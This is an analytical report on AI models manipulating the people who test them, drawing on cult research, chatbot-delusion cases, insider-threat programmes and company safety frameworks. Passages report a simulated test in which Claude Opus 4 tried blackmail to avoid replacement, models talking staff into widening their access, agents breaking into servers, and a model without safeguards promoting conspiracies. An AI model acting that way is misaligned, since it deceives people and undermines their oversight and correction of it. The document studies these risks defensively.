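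The American Psychological Association (1987) refused to accept a report on the subject by its own task force, led by Singer, saying it lacked "scientific rigor". One outside reviewer, Jeffrey Fisher, pointed out that the task force had only flawed studies and anecdotes to work with. Another, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, wrote that psychologists knew little about persuasion techniques, honest or deceptive, and should admit it.

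Some opponents of the brainwashing theory treat the board's rejection of the report as a scientific verdict against the theory. ICSA's *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, from an association critical of cults, disputes that reading. The 1987 memo supports the objection, because the board also wrote there that it lacked enough information to take a position. The American Psychological Association had also withdrawn from a court brief attacking Singer's view, and it explained in a 1989 memo that withdrawing endorsed neither side.

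Barker had firmer evidence because she counted everyone who attended. She followed more than 1,000 people who went to residential workshops run by the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, reports that 90% did not join, and that most of those who did had left voluntarily within two years. A similar American study of 104 potential recruits had much the same result. Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book, adds that 4% of the guests were full-time members two years later. So out of every 1,000 guests, about 100 joined for more than a week, and about 40 were still members after two years.

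The church tried hard to recruit people. Sexton describes hosts who smothered guests with affection, never left them alone and withheld important facts. Of the church's American members, 18% said they realised whose church it was only after they joined.

So people could resist the pressure, and its effects could wear off, but it changed a few lives completely. One member Barker met had a good history degree from Cambridge and had given up his career prospects to hand out tracts and sell flowers in the street. Barker found no trait that clearly marked joiners as suggestible, which fits the poor results of screening people for susceptibility to AI.

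An AI company would be in serious trouble if 4% of the staff exposed to a model came to act on the model's behalf, even though a church that keeps 4% of its guests grows slowly. The 4% figure can't be applied to AI staff, because Barker's guests had volunteered for a weekend of religion and could go home afterwards. But the pattern of only a few people staying suggests giving everyone a light follow-up and keeping most of the effort for the few who need it.

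### How people leave

The sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had voluntarily left three religious groups with 45 who had stayed. Of the leavers, 91% felt they had taken part entirely by choice. A critical *Book Review* (1991) of his study quotes his finding of an "almost complete absence of brainwashing accusations". Members tended to leave after spending time outside the group's insulated life, forming a close relationship that the group didn't control, or discovering that leaders fell short of their own ideals.

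James Beckford, who interviewed 26 former members of the Unification Church and many relatives, estimated that about 75% of its British recruits left within a year. In a survey of former members of various groups, published in 2009, most had left on their own. They said the manipulation and contradictions they had noticed mattered most in their decision to leave.

These studies can't show that time away or an outside friend causes people to leave, because someone who already has doubts may go home more often and look for friends elsewhere. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, points out that people can also stay for years despite having doubts because they have a spouse and children in the group or have lost touch with everyone outside it.

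From the early 1970s, some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced their group. The psychologist Michael Langone surveyed parents about 62 attempts. In 39 cases the child left the group at once, and 6 of the other 23 left later, for a total of 73%. About the same share of Beckford's recruits left within a year without being kidnapped. The comparison is rough because deprogrammers probably dealt with more committed members, but Langone had no control group for a better one. Barker reports that many people went back to their group more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents.

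Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman surveyed more than 400 former cult members. Those who had been deprogrammed said they needed 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the rest. This seems to favour force, but the survey covered only people who had left. It therefore missed everyone who returned to a group after a failed deprogramming, and these may have been the people whom force harmed most.

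*Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes exit counselling, the voluntary method that replaced deprogramming. An exit counsellor first prepares the family and friends, then talks with the member, who has agreed to the meeting, and argues from within the group's own values. In one small study, 10 of 15 interventions succeeded, but the study included both exit counselling and deprogramming, so it can't show which works better. The main reasons to prefer exit counselling are that it is legal and doesn't destroy trust.

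Much of the disagreement arises because researchers asked different people. About 70% of Conway and Siegelman's sample had gone through deprogramming, compared with 13% of the 308 people Langone later surveyed. Barker found that believers in brainwashing relied mostly on former members, particularly deprogrammed ones, who condemn their groups more harshly than people who left by choice. A researcher who meets only unhappy former members misses the 900 in every 1,000 guests who went home after the workshop. People's accounts also become more selective over the years. An AI company should therefore interview evaluators soon after they finish, including those who seem well.

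Clinical research adds a reason to keep checking. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* describes people who seem well adjusted while in an abusive group but report anxiety, depression, dissociation or trauma symptoms after they leave. We can't tell from such studies how common this is, because people in distress are the most likely to take part. Former members interviewed for *Being in-between* said that medication helped only partly. Those who received trauma therapy called it life-changing, and they valued contact with other former members just as highly. Friends and relatives outside the group also helped, although it took time to trust anyone.

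### People who came out of chatbot-fed delusions

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project had collected through its website. People who said a chatbot had harmed them wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners or friends wrote the rest. Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 reports described delusions, most often a belief that the AI was conscious.

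Only 8 of the 185 reports (4%) mentioned recovery, and 30 described continuing symptoms. These counts can't show how many people recover, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about recovery, and people who get better may never fill in a form about harm. The clinicians also often disagreed about whether a report described recovery.

The evidence on what ended the delusions is mostly individual stories. WAER (2026), an American public radio station, describes how Allan Brooks, a Canadian, contacted officials in two countries about cybersecurity threats that ChatGPT claimed he had discovered. Nobody replied, and he began to doubt ChatGPT's claims. He stopped believing them when he asked Google's chatbot about them.

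The same report describes James, who spent $900 on a computer that he hoped to use to free a chatbot from its developer. According to Michigan Public (2026), he recognised himself in a newspaper article about another man and texted it to friends. They had known about his project but not how deeply it had absorbed him, and they replied with sympathy.

The writer Alterman describes a relative, "Bob", who had investigated things for a living and had a background in robotics. After a week of conversation with a chatbot persona called Nova, Bob believed that it was conscious and needed his protection. Sceptical friends questioned Nova, but he still believed this. He stopped believing it when Alterman had the chatbot switch between several personalities while he listened. Bob was embarrassed, and Alterman told him that some very clever people had made the same mistake.

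Brooks and Bob each saw something from outside the original conversation that their belief couldn't easily explain. But all three men recovered and were willing to have their stories told. Others may have seen equally good evidence and explained it away, and we wouldn't hear about them in the same way. Brooks was also lucky that his second chatbot disagreed with the first, since it could just as easily have agreed.

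Support groups mainly offer people company, rather than arguing with them. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the Human Line Project runs a 24-hour online chat, so that members have people to talk to when they might otherwise open a chatbot, and holds four video meetings a week. It vets newcomers because hecklers disrupted early meetings. It also helps families. Futurism's *Reality Check* describes a moderator who messaged back and forth with a mother while her son was in crisis downstairs. Nobody has compared people who join these groups with similar people who don't.

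Studies of online posts have found similar results. In *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), people described recovering by cutting back, rebuilding routines and seeing other people, and they resented being treated as irrational even when they were in distress. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that deleting the app worked for some users but not others, and that one user succeeded by replacing it with old friends.

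Ordinary treatment can fall short if nobody addresses the patient's chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old with psychosis who had improved only a little after six weeks of medication, while growing more secretive and spending most evenings alone with an AI. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* proposes adding family support and teaching patients how chatbots reinforce delusions, but presents this as an untested suggestion.

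People can stay attached after they stop believing. In chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected, one participant accepted that the chatbot was "just an AI" and excused it for not knowing that it had lied, but then reproached it for not being a truer friend.

### What corrects a false belief

Experiments on milder beliefs provide better evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI model argue against it. The first of their two experiments used GPT-4, had 1,290 participants and changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

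| Conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse, although the experiment could have missed differences of less than about 6 points. Without facts, the AI used more stories and appeals to empathy, which had little effect. Even in the standard version, participants only moved from about 80 to about 70, and only one in six of those who had leaned towards believing ended up leaning the other way.

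Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied a situation closer to that of an employee misled by a model. People discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure of with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. When it argued for the theory, their belief rose by 13.6 points. The researchers then told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below its starting level. The ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results.

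This is the best evidence that a company can undo a model's influence by interviewing people afterwards, but the case was an easy one. An AI corrected the participants minutes after the deception, on a subject they weren't committed to. An evaluator, however, may have held a mistaken view for months and made decisions based on it.

Correcting a list of false claims may also not be enough. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, partly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Whoever interviews an evaluator therefore has to supply the missing context as well as correct the false claims.

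The deceived participants' trust in AI also rose, slightly more than that of people whom the AI had argued out of a theory. An evaluator who speaks warmly of a model after a long posting may have found it useful, but that warmth is not evidence that the model was honest.

### Leave, friends and interviews

After a long posting, a company could give evaluators a few weeks of other work without access to the model they tested. If 40% of a shift in opinion survives for a month, as experiments on single conversations suggest, and the shift fades by the same proportion each week, about 63% remains after two weeks and 16% after two months. Two weeks is therefore too short to rely on fading. The break would mainly help evaluators think about the model with some detachment, as time away seems to have done for some cult members.

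Leave after a posting should give people more contact with other people. An evaluator sent home alone for two weeks can still open a chatbot on a personal phone, and might be better off joining another team. If every posting ends with leave, colleagues have no reason to wonder why someone is taking it.

A company can easily damage its evaluators' outside friendships, which are hard to arrange. Long hours take up the evenings when evaluators would see friends, and confidentiality rules leave them unsure what they may say. The company could write down what evaluators may tell anyone, such as that they have grown fond of a model or that it has changed their mind about something important. It could also pay for an outside counsellor, bound by a confidentiality agreement, with whom they could discuss the details.

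Barker's experience suggests who should interview evaluators. Members of the Unification Church talked to her about matters they couldn't raise with outsiders, whom they thought satanic, or with fellow members, who might report their doubts. She also helped parents and children talk to each other again, because she understood both sides and had no emotional stake. The equivalent for an evaluator is an interviewer who understands the models but has no say over the evaluator's career and did not work on the same test.

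Before the first session, each evaluator could write down what they think of the model, what permissions it should have and what would change their mind. After testing, an interviewer would go through the same questions, ask for the evidence behind each change and check it outside the chat. A second interview a month later could catch problems that appear only after contact ends. Three hours with each of ten evaluators would take 30 hours, which is modest compared with 200 hours of testing.

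The company could also ask a colleague, if the evaluator agrees. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, relatives and friends mentioned a loss of insight 38 percentage points more often than the affected people did. People who have lost perspective are poor judges of whether they have, though some of the gap may exist because relatives write in about more severe cases.

The advice not to shame people rests on self-reports and on the harm done by forced deprogramming. No experiment has tested whether shame slows recovery, but the advice is easy to follow. The company can tell evaluators at the start that a capable model will probably change their minds about some things, and that admitting this won't be held against them. This assurance doesn't cover breaking a security rule, which calls for a different procedure. An interviewer should also be ready to find that the evaluator is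 right, since a model can persuade people of true things.

### A chatbot without a congregation

The comparison with cults is weakest on community. People who leave a cult may lose their friends, their home and sometimes their marriage, while an evaluator who stops talking to a model keeps their job and colleagues. If the prospect of those losses keeps people in cults, recovering from a model's influence should usually be easier. It is harder in another way, because a former cult member can move to another town, while an engineer may find the same model built into every tool at work.

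A secretive workplace can supply the missing community. Staff may work long hours towards a goal they consider historic, have mostly colleagues for friends, own shares they would lose by leaving, and be forbidden to discuss their work with anyone else. Even if nobody intends this as control, it limits what people hear from outside, which was one of Lifton's conditions, and makes disagreeing harder. If a model shifted the outlook of a whole team, as Dassanayake and colleagues fear, an evaluator who returned to their earlier views would be at odds with their friends.

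The evidence on whether such agreement blocks correction is fairly encouraging. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, an AI's arguments lowered belief by about 7 points even among people who said that most or all of those close to them shared the theory, compared with about 13 points among all participants. However, those participants talked to the AI privately and didn't have to face their friends afterward. An interviewer from the same team would share its assumptions, so at least one interviewer should come from outside the company.

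Unlike an exit counsellor, who has to rely on what a former member remembers, the interviewer can check the company's transcripts to see what the model said and when the evaluator began to agree with it.

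## Insider-threat programmes, and telling manipulation from honest conviction

If an evaluator's views change after months of working with a model, the model may have misled them or shown them something true. Insider-threat programmes, which governments and companies run to prevent harm by people with authorised access, can limit what the evaluator does in either case. They help much less in deciding whether the evaluator is right.

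### How the programmes work

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, passed a large amount of classified material to WikiLeaks. The following year President Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up an insider-threat programme, and minimum standards followed in 2012. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) define the threat as an insider using authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States.

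Most programmes start by limiting access. Under "least privilege", people can reach only the files and systems their current job requires. Staff tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs, so the company also has to remove permissions they no longer need. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in Carnegie Mellon University's guide for organisations, pair least privilege with separation of duties, which means no one person controls every step of a sensitive task.

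Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single dangerous step. For example, when one employee requests a copy of a model's weights, the system will not make the copy until a second employee approves it under their own login. The second person should check independently where the copy is going and why. This works best for rare, well-defined actions, such as copying weights or switching off monitoring, because someone who has to approve forty requests a day will soon stop reading them.

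Activity logs record who opened, copied or changed what. US agencies must be able to monitor activity on their classified networks, and staff sign an agreement acknowledging this. An AI company can go further by linking a change in permissions to the preceding conversation with the model, but somebody has to read the logs in time for them to prevent anything.

Colleagues may notice things that logs don't record. The US standards require training on warning signs within 30 days of starting work and every year after, and a secure electronic way to report concerns. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, cite a study of insider attacks on financial firms in which other people knew specific details of the plan in 31% of cases. Coworkers were among them in 64% of those cases, or about a fifth of all the attacks. Shaw and Sellers explain that coworkers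 may keep quiet because they don't want to ruin someone's career, fear retribution or think management favours the person.

Finally, a central team puts the information together. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) recommends that security, personnel and computer staff plan the programme with lawyers and with officials responsible for privacy and whistleblowers. The programme joins these offices because each sees only part of a case. A security officer might see that an engineer has asked three times for a model to have more access, while only the manager knows that the engineer no longer lets colleagues review his work.

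An AI company shouldn't copy this arrangement in full. US programmes can draw on payroll records, disciplinary files and lie-detector reports. If a company also gave its security team the answers from evaluators' monthly check-ins, evaluators would soon start saying that everything was fine. Instead, whoever runs the check-ins could tell the security team only about threats to break a security rule, and let staff know about this exception beforehand.

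### Whether they prevent harm

Public evidence on these programmes mostly shows whether agencies adopted the measures, not whether the measures prevent harm. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge number of classified files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013, the agency planned 40 improvements. The Pentagon's inspector general audited seven of them. Government Executive (2017) reports that the NSA had carried out four, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, but FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes those four as implemented or partially implemented. The NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with special access or fully introduced technology to monitor them.

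The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the safety of the country's nuclear weapons, set up its insider-threat programme in 2014. Nine years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had still not met seven of the 26 minimum standards, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. Independent reviewers had by then made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, Defense One (2023) reports. The department had revised its order on the programme by April 2025, according to GAO (2025).

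Both agencies had lapses despite strong reasons to act and auditors checking on them, so an AI company should expect lapses too. The audits don't show how many leaks the measures prevented, because there was no similar agency without the measures to compare against, and an employee's decision not to steal a file leaves no record.

There is also little evidence on false alarms, but simple arithmetic shows why they matter. Suppose a company uses software to watch 3,000 exposed staff for unusual behaviour, and it wrongly flags each person on one working day in 1,000. That makes three false alarms a day, or about 690 in a year of 230 working days. If two employees were acting on a model's behalf and the software caught both, only about one alarm in 350 would be correct. Investigating the false alarms at two hours each would take most of one person's working year.

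The company can reduce this number by watching for a few actions instead of for unusual people. Attempts to copy the weights outside the approved system are rare and serious, so each one is worth investigating. An employee who works late and has become withdrawn may be misled by a model, but is far more likely to be tired, unhappy or busy.

### The critical path, and people who aren't on it

Shaw and Sellers use the term "critical path" for the way employees come to harm their organisations. It begins with personal predispositions, such as a drinking problem or a history of breaking rules. The person then comes under stress at home, at work or over money, and behaves in ways that worry colleagues. The organisation ignores this or responds badly. Risk grows as these factors accumulate, though most people with some of them never do any harm. Good management can also turn a person back.

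In one study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they gave secrets to a foreign government. They also report that 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for lateness, arguments, security violations or other worrying behaviour.

Such figures are little help in deciding whom to suspect without a comparison group. If 60% of ordinary employees also had a bad experience at work over the same period, about 600 people in an organisation of 1,000 with one spy would show the warning sign. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and propose their model mainly as a way to assess people who have already caused concern.

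The model fits a manipulated employee badly. Shaw and Sellers state that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". That may be true of hostile acts, but an evaluator who approves a flawed safety test because an AI system explained the flaw away isn't hostile, and may be sober, popular and proud of their work. Security Magazine's *Inside the mind of an insider threat* suggests that people who cause harm through negligence or outside manipulation follow a shorter and less visible path than malicious insiders. This is a trade magazine's opinion, but it seems right, because such people have no plan to hide or grievance to express.

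The case files have a similar gap. Gardner and colleagues based their advice on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. Their collection includes unintentional harm, but an evaluator who honestly writes a mistaken report has probably broken no law and so would not appear in it.

The last stage of the path does apply here, because a company can respond badly to a sincere employee as easily as to a hostile one. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage incidents against computer systems in critical infrastructure. They also describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's computers several years later. He said security staff had humiliated him. His explanation is a convenient excuse, and people who commit sabotage may already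 have been more dangerous than other employees before they were dismissed. Still, the evidence is one more reason not to shame an employee who admits that a model changed their mind.

### Treating the model as the insider

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) applies the same insider-threat practices to the AI. Martin once led the British government's agency for this kind of security, and Mercer works on AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition fits a machine equally well.

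Martin and Mercer divide the safeguards into checks before trusting someone, checks afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and a good security culture. For a new employee, the checks beforehand include references and criminal records. For an AI, they include testing its behaviour and examining its training data. Access controls, monitoring and reporting channels apply to both. Martin and Mercer point out that most known human insiders turned harmful only after they joined. An AI may also change after a company starts using it, yet an upgrade may get less scrutiny than the original version.

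They focus mainly on harm by the AI itself, so they say little about what to do with an employee it has misled. They do suggest that an AI might persuade a systems manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its work otherwise. Their framework also helps describe that manager's position. They consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, recruits and directs them. A model that manipulates an employee is in the recruiter's role, but it operates inside the organisation and has the company's permission to talk to staff all day.

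Some of their assumptions soon became outdated. In March 2025 they thought an AI was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owner was about to retire it. Two months later, Anthropic published a simulated test in which Claude Opus 4 usually tried to blackmail an engineer when it faced replacement. A simulation doesn't show what a model would do in a real office, but a company should not relax its checks on a model in its final weeks of use.

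Martin and Mercer also want AI to help spot human insiders, for example by searching through access logs. A company that does this should not use the model under test, because that model would then influence which of its own evaluators came under suspicion. Martin and Mercer fairly describe the evidence on both human and AI insiders as "flimsy". That is a reason to borrow the simple measures first, such as two-person approval, which doesn't depend on a theory of why people go wrong.

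### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing an unreleased chatbot system called LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful language. When he discussed religion with it, he noticed that it talked about its rights and personhood, and he asked it more about them. He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. The Washington Post reported that LaMDA also changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

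In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document that included his conversations with LaMDA. Senior staff looked into his claim and rejected it. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy, and he made his claim and a transcript public. Google dismissed him in July, saying he had persistently violated its employment and data-security policies. It also called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded".

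Google's stated reason was therefore Lemoine's disclosures, not his beliefs, although his beliefs led him to make them. He resembles the sincere advocate Dassanayake and colleagues describe, but that doesn't show that LaMDA manipulated him.

Nobody has shown that LaMDA aimed to convince Lemoine. Google explained that such systems follow the user's lead and can talk fluently about any fantastical topic, including what it is like to be an ice-cream dinosaur. A chatbot will therefore probably talk about its soul if a user asks about it. On a broad definition of manipulation, misleading answers can still manipulate a person without any plan behind them, but Lemoine's own beliefs also seem to have contributed a good deal to his conclusion. He was an ordained priest, and he told The Washington Post that he had reached it as a priest rather than as a scientist.

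Google also said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. That counts against the idea that LaMDA could convince almost anyone, but it doesn't show what happened to Lemoine, since the others may have talked about different things or kept their opinions to themselves. Google would have needed a record of Lemoine's earlier views on machine sentience to judge whether the conversations changed him.

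Most experts who commented thought that LaMDA was not sentient, and they had good reasons. But even if Blake Lemoine was wrong to believe it was, that would not show that he was manipulated, because people often reach false conclusions without anyone manipulating them.

### Asking people who have not used the model

In one proposed test, the company gives the employee's reasons to people who have had no exposure to the model, and they judge those reasons without the model's help. This way, the company doesn't have to determine what happened in the employee's mind.

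Suppose an evaluator comes to think that a model should have internet access. She writes down her argument, the evidence for each step and what would change her mind, all without using the model. A colleague who disagrees writes the opposing case, also without the model. Three people who have never used the model read both, check the facts elsewhere and write separate verdicts before they talk. If possible, they should not know which case the exposed evaluator wrote. The company could also include arguments for the same conclusion by unexposed staff, without telling the judges, to find out whether they simply dislike the conclusion.

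The judges assess whether the reasons support the request, which is what the company has to decide. They should not diagnose the evaluator. For example, imagine that judges reject 70% of arguments from manipulated employees and 30% from everybody else, and that a model has manipulated one in twenty of the employees who bring an argument. The share of rejected arguments that come from manipulated employees is then

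(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 11%

So even with a fairly discriminating panel, nearly nine in ten of the people whose arguments fail would have made a bad argument without having been manipulated. The percentages are invented, and nobody has tried this procedure on staff who have worked with a manipulative model.

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of discrediting a belief by pointing to its origin. If a model flatters an engineer into reading a security report that describes a real hole in the system, the hole is still there. The proposed test largely avoids this fallacy because judges look at the hole and not at the flattery. Origins do matter when an employee asks others to take their word for something. If an evaluator's only reason is "I've worked with it for months and I trust it", a history of flattery makes that trust weaker evidence.

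Evidence that exists only in the conversation is harder to deal with. Lemoine's evidence, for example, was largely what LaMDA had said to him. A judge can't assess such evidence fairly without reading the transcript, but reading all of it exposes the judge to the same possible manipulation. Reading is probably safer than talking, because the system can't respond to the reader's doubts, but in earlier experiments a single written message had about two-thirds of the persuasive effect of a conversation.

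The company could let the judges read selected passages, chosen by both sides, and have another employee put the same questions to the model in a new conversation. If the model gives the opposite answer when a question is worded slightly differently, its first answer was weak evidence. Something like this happened when a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It answered no and described itself as a dialogue agent. Lemoine replied that she had treated it like a robot, so it had behaved like one. He may have been right about why the answers differed, but he had treated LaMDA like a person, so the same explanation undermines his own transcript.

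Some claims are much easier to check outside the conversation than others. A colleague can run code or repeat an experiment that a model suggested, but there may be no such check for a claim about the model's inner life or good intentions. In that case, the panel should be free to answer "we can't tell", and the company should base its decision on what would happen if the claim were false.

Unexposed judges can also fail in the same way as the evaluator, because the model's argument may persuade them when she restates it in her own words. If her facts are all true but selected to favour one side, checking them won't reveal the problem. The opposing case is meant to supply what she left out. Judges may also reject a good argument because it would delay a product they own shares in, so at least one should come from outside the company. In a company where everybody uses the model, there may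 be no unexposed judges unless managers set a few people aside before work with it begins.

### When disagreement becomes dangerous

A company that can blame an employee's criticism on manipulation by a model can dismiss any concern. It can treat a calm manner as evidence of subtle manipulation and an upset one as evidence that the manipulation worked. Since nothing employees say could prove that they reached their views independently, careful people will stop raising concerns.

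Staff at AI companies already have reasons to worry about the consequences of disagreeing. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides of a case that became public in October 2026. Neither account involves manipulation by an AI.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

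The three researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he had been told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

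Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company may have to keep the details of an investigation private, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while pursuing a good cause. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If that happened, OpenAI would find it harder to learn when a model had influenced somebody, because an employee who is nervous about voicing an unpopular opinion won't volunteer that it came from a chatbot.

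The US government's 2011 order is a useful precedent because it bars the bodies it created from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The National Insider Threat Task Force also tells agencies to use their programmes to watch for anomalous behaviour and "not to monitor people". That distinction is hard to maintain, because watching behaviour means watching the people involved. Neither rule binds a private AI company.

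A company could make disputes like the one at OpenAI less likely by agreeing in advance what staff may tell an outside evaluator. Staff who were unsure could ask someone who doesn't report to the managers whose decisions the evaluator is examining. A written answer would protect employees who followed it and give the company a clear case against any who ignored it.

### Restricting powers instead of opinions

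A company has less need to tell manipulation from honest conviction if its rules don't depend on the difference. For example, a rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights applies to every employee, whatever they believe about the model. It stops any one employee from releasing the model alone, and nobody has to prove they are thinking clearly to keep their job.

| Rule | If a model has misled the employee | If the employee is right |
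|---|---|---|
| Two people must approve any copy of the weights | One person's mistake can't release the model | The employee can still argue for a change |
| Evaluators can't change a model's permissions | Somebody else examines the request | A good request goes through, with some delay |
| Staff who argue for fewer restrictions lose their access | The company may stop one bad request, but others hide their views | The company punishes good advice |
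| Staff may not discuss whether a model deserves moral consideration | Colleagues never hear the argument or answer it | The company may go on doing wrong |

The last two rules would also make manipulation harder to find. Employees who are forbidden to discuss a strange new belief may have only the model to talk to about it, and may never meet someone who knows why it is wrong.

A belief should sometimes affect a person's access. An engineer who says that a model is suffering is expressing an opinion, but if he adds that he would copy it to a safe place given the chance, he is saying that he might break a rule. The company should then remove his access to the weights, as it would for someone who threatened to sell them, and it can do so without deciding whether the model suffers. It should also give him a way to argue his case and regain access. A sudden change of view after long contact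 with a model is weaker evidence, and justifies an interview rather than a penalty.

Rules about conduct can restrict opinions. A confidentiality policy covers what people share, but managers who enforce it only against critics are punishing criticism. A company could have an outside reviewer compare how it treated similar breaches by supporters and opponents of its plans.

Restricting people's powers protects less against influence on those whose job is to make decisions. An executive who chooses when to release a model must have that power, and nobody will be able to tell from a log that bad advice shaped the choice. A model could also persuade most of the leadership to abolish the two-person rule through a proper vote. A company can guard against this by making its most important safeguards slow to remove, for example by requiring a month's delay and the agreement of somebody who has never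 used the model.

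## What companies do now, and what a full protocol would add

AI companies test their models for manipulation mainly to protect customers and the public. Employees who use a model before its release get less explicit protection. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". Google DeepMind has since published rules that cover part of internal deployment, in enough detail to show how they apply to staff.

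### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to probably cause severe harm. The company measures this harm against a world without generative AI. It calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it.

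Google DeepMind classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that a person uses the model to manipulate other people. It assesses a new model against its manipulation threshold before the first external release, though it may run lighter checks earlier. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must show that its deployment safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but only for external use. Google's own engineers could therefore work with such a model without those safeguards.

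The company also considered misuse by insiders and decided that its ordinary controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, were enough. They may be enough for employees who want to misuse a model, but an employee whom a model has misled would have passed the same background check.

Staff get some protection from a separate part of the framework, which deals with misaligned models. It applies once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal uses. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Its list of measures also includes auditing the model and limiting what it can do. These measures all apply to the model, and the list doesn't include a limit on how long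 employees may talk to it or any follow-up with them afterwards.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for highly manipulative models, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This argument is reasonable for the public but weaker inside an AI company, where one misled engineer with access to the weights could cause harm in an afternoon.

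Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of the four main risk areas. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to assessing that model against the manipulation threshold, and the company also had outside testers examine it. The report places both the assessment and the outside tests under misuse, but its chapter on misuse safeguards, which has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, has none on manipulation.

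An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes much of the 2026 update but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability. That lack of accountability matters more for staff than for the public, because outside researchers can test a released model but can't see how a company's engineers use an unreleased one.

### Other companies and governments

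xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. The company groups it with weapons and cyberattacks as a "dual-use" ability, one that people could use for good or ill, so its main concern is again what users might do to others.

OpenAI, by contrast, tracked persuasion as one of four dangers in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, but removed it from the April 2025 version. It said it would handle the problem by other means, including rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The ban on campaigning protects voters rather than engineers, but the rules for models' behaviour could protect both if they also apply to the versions staff use.

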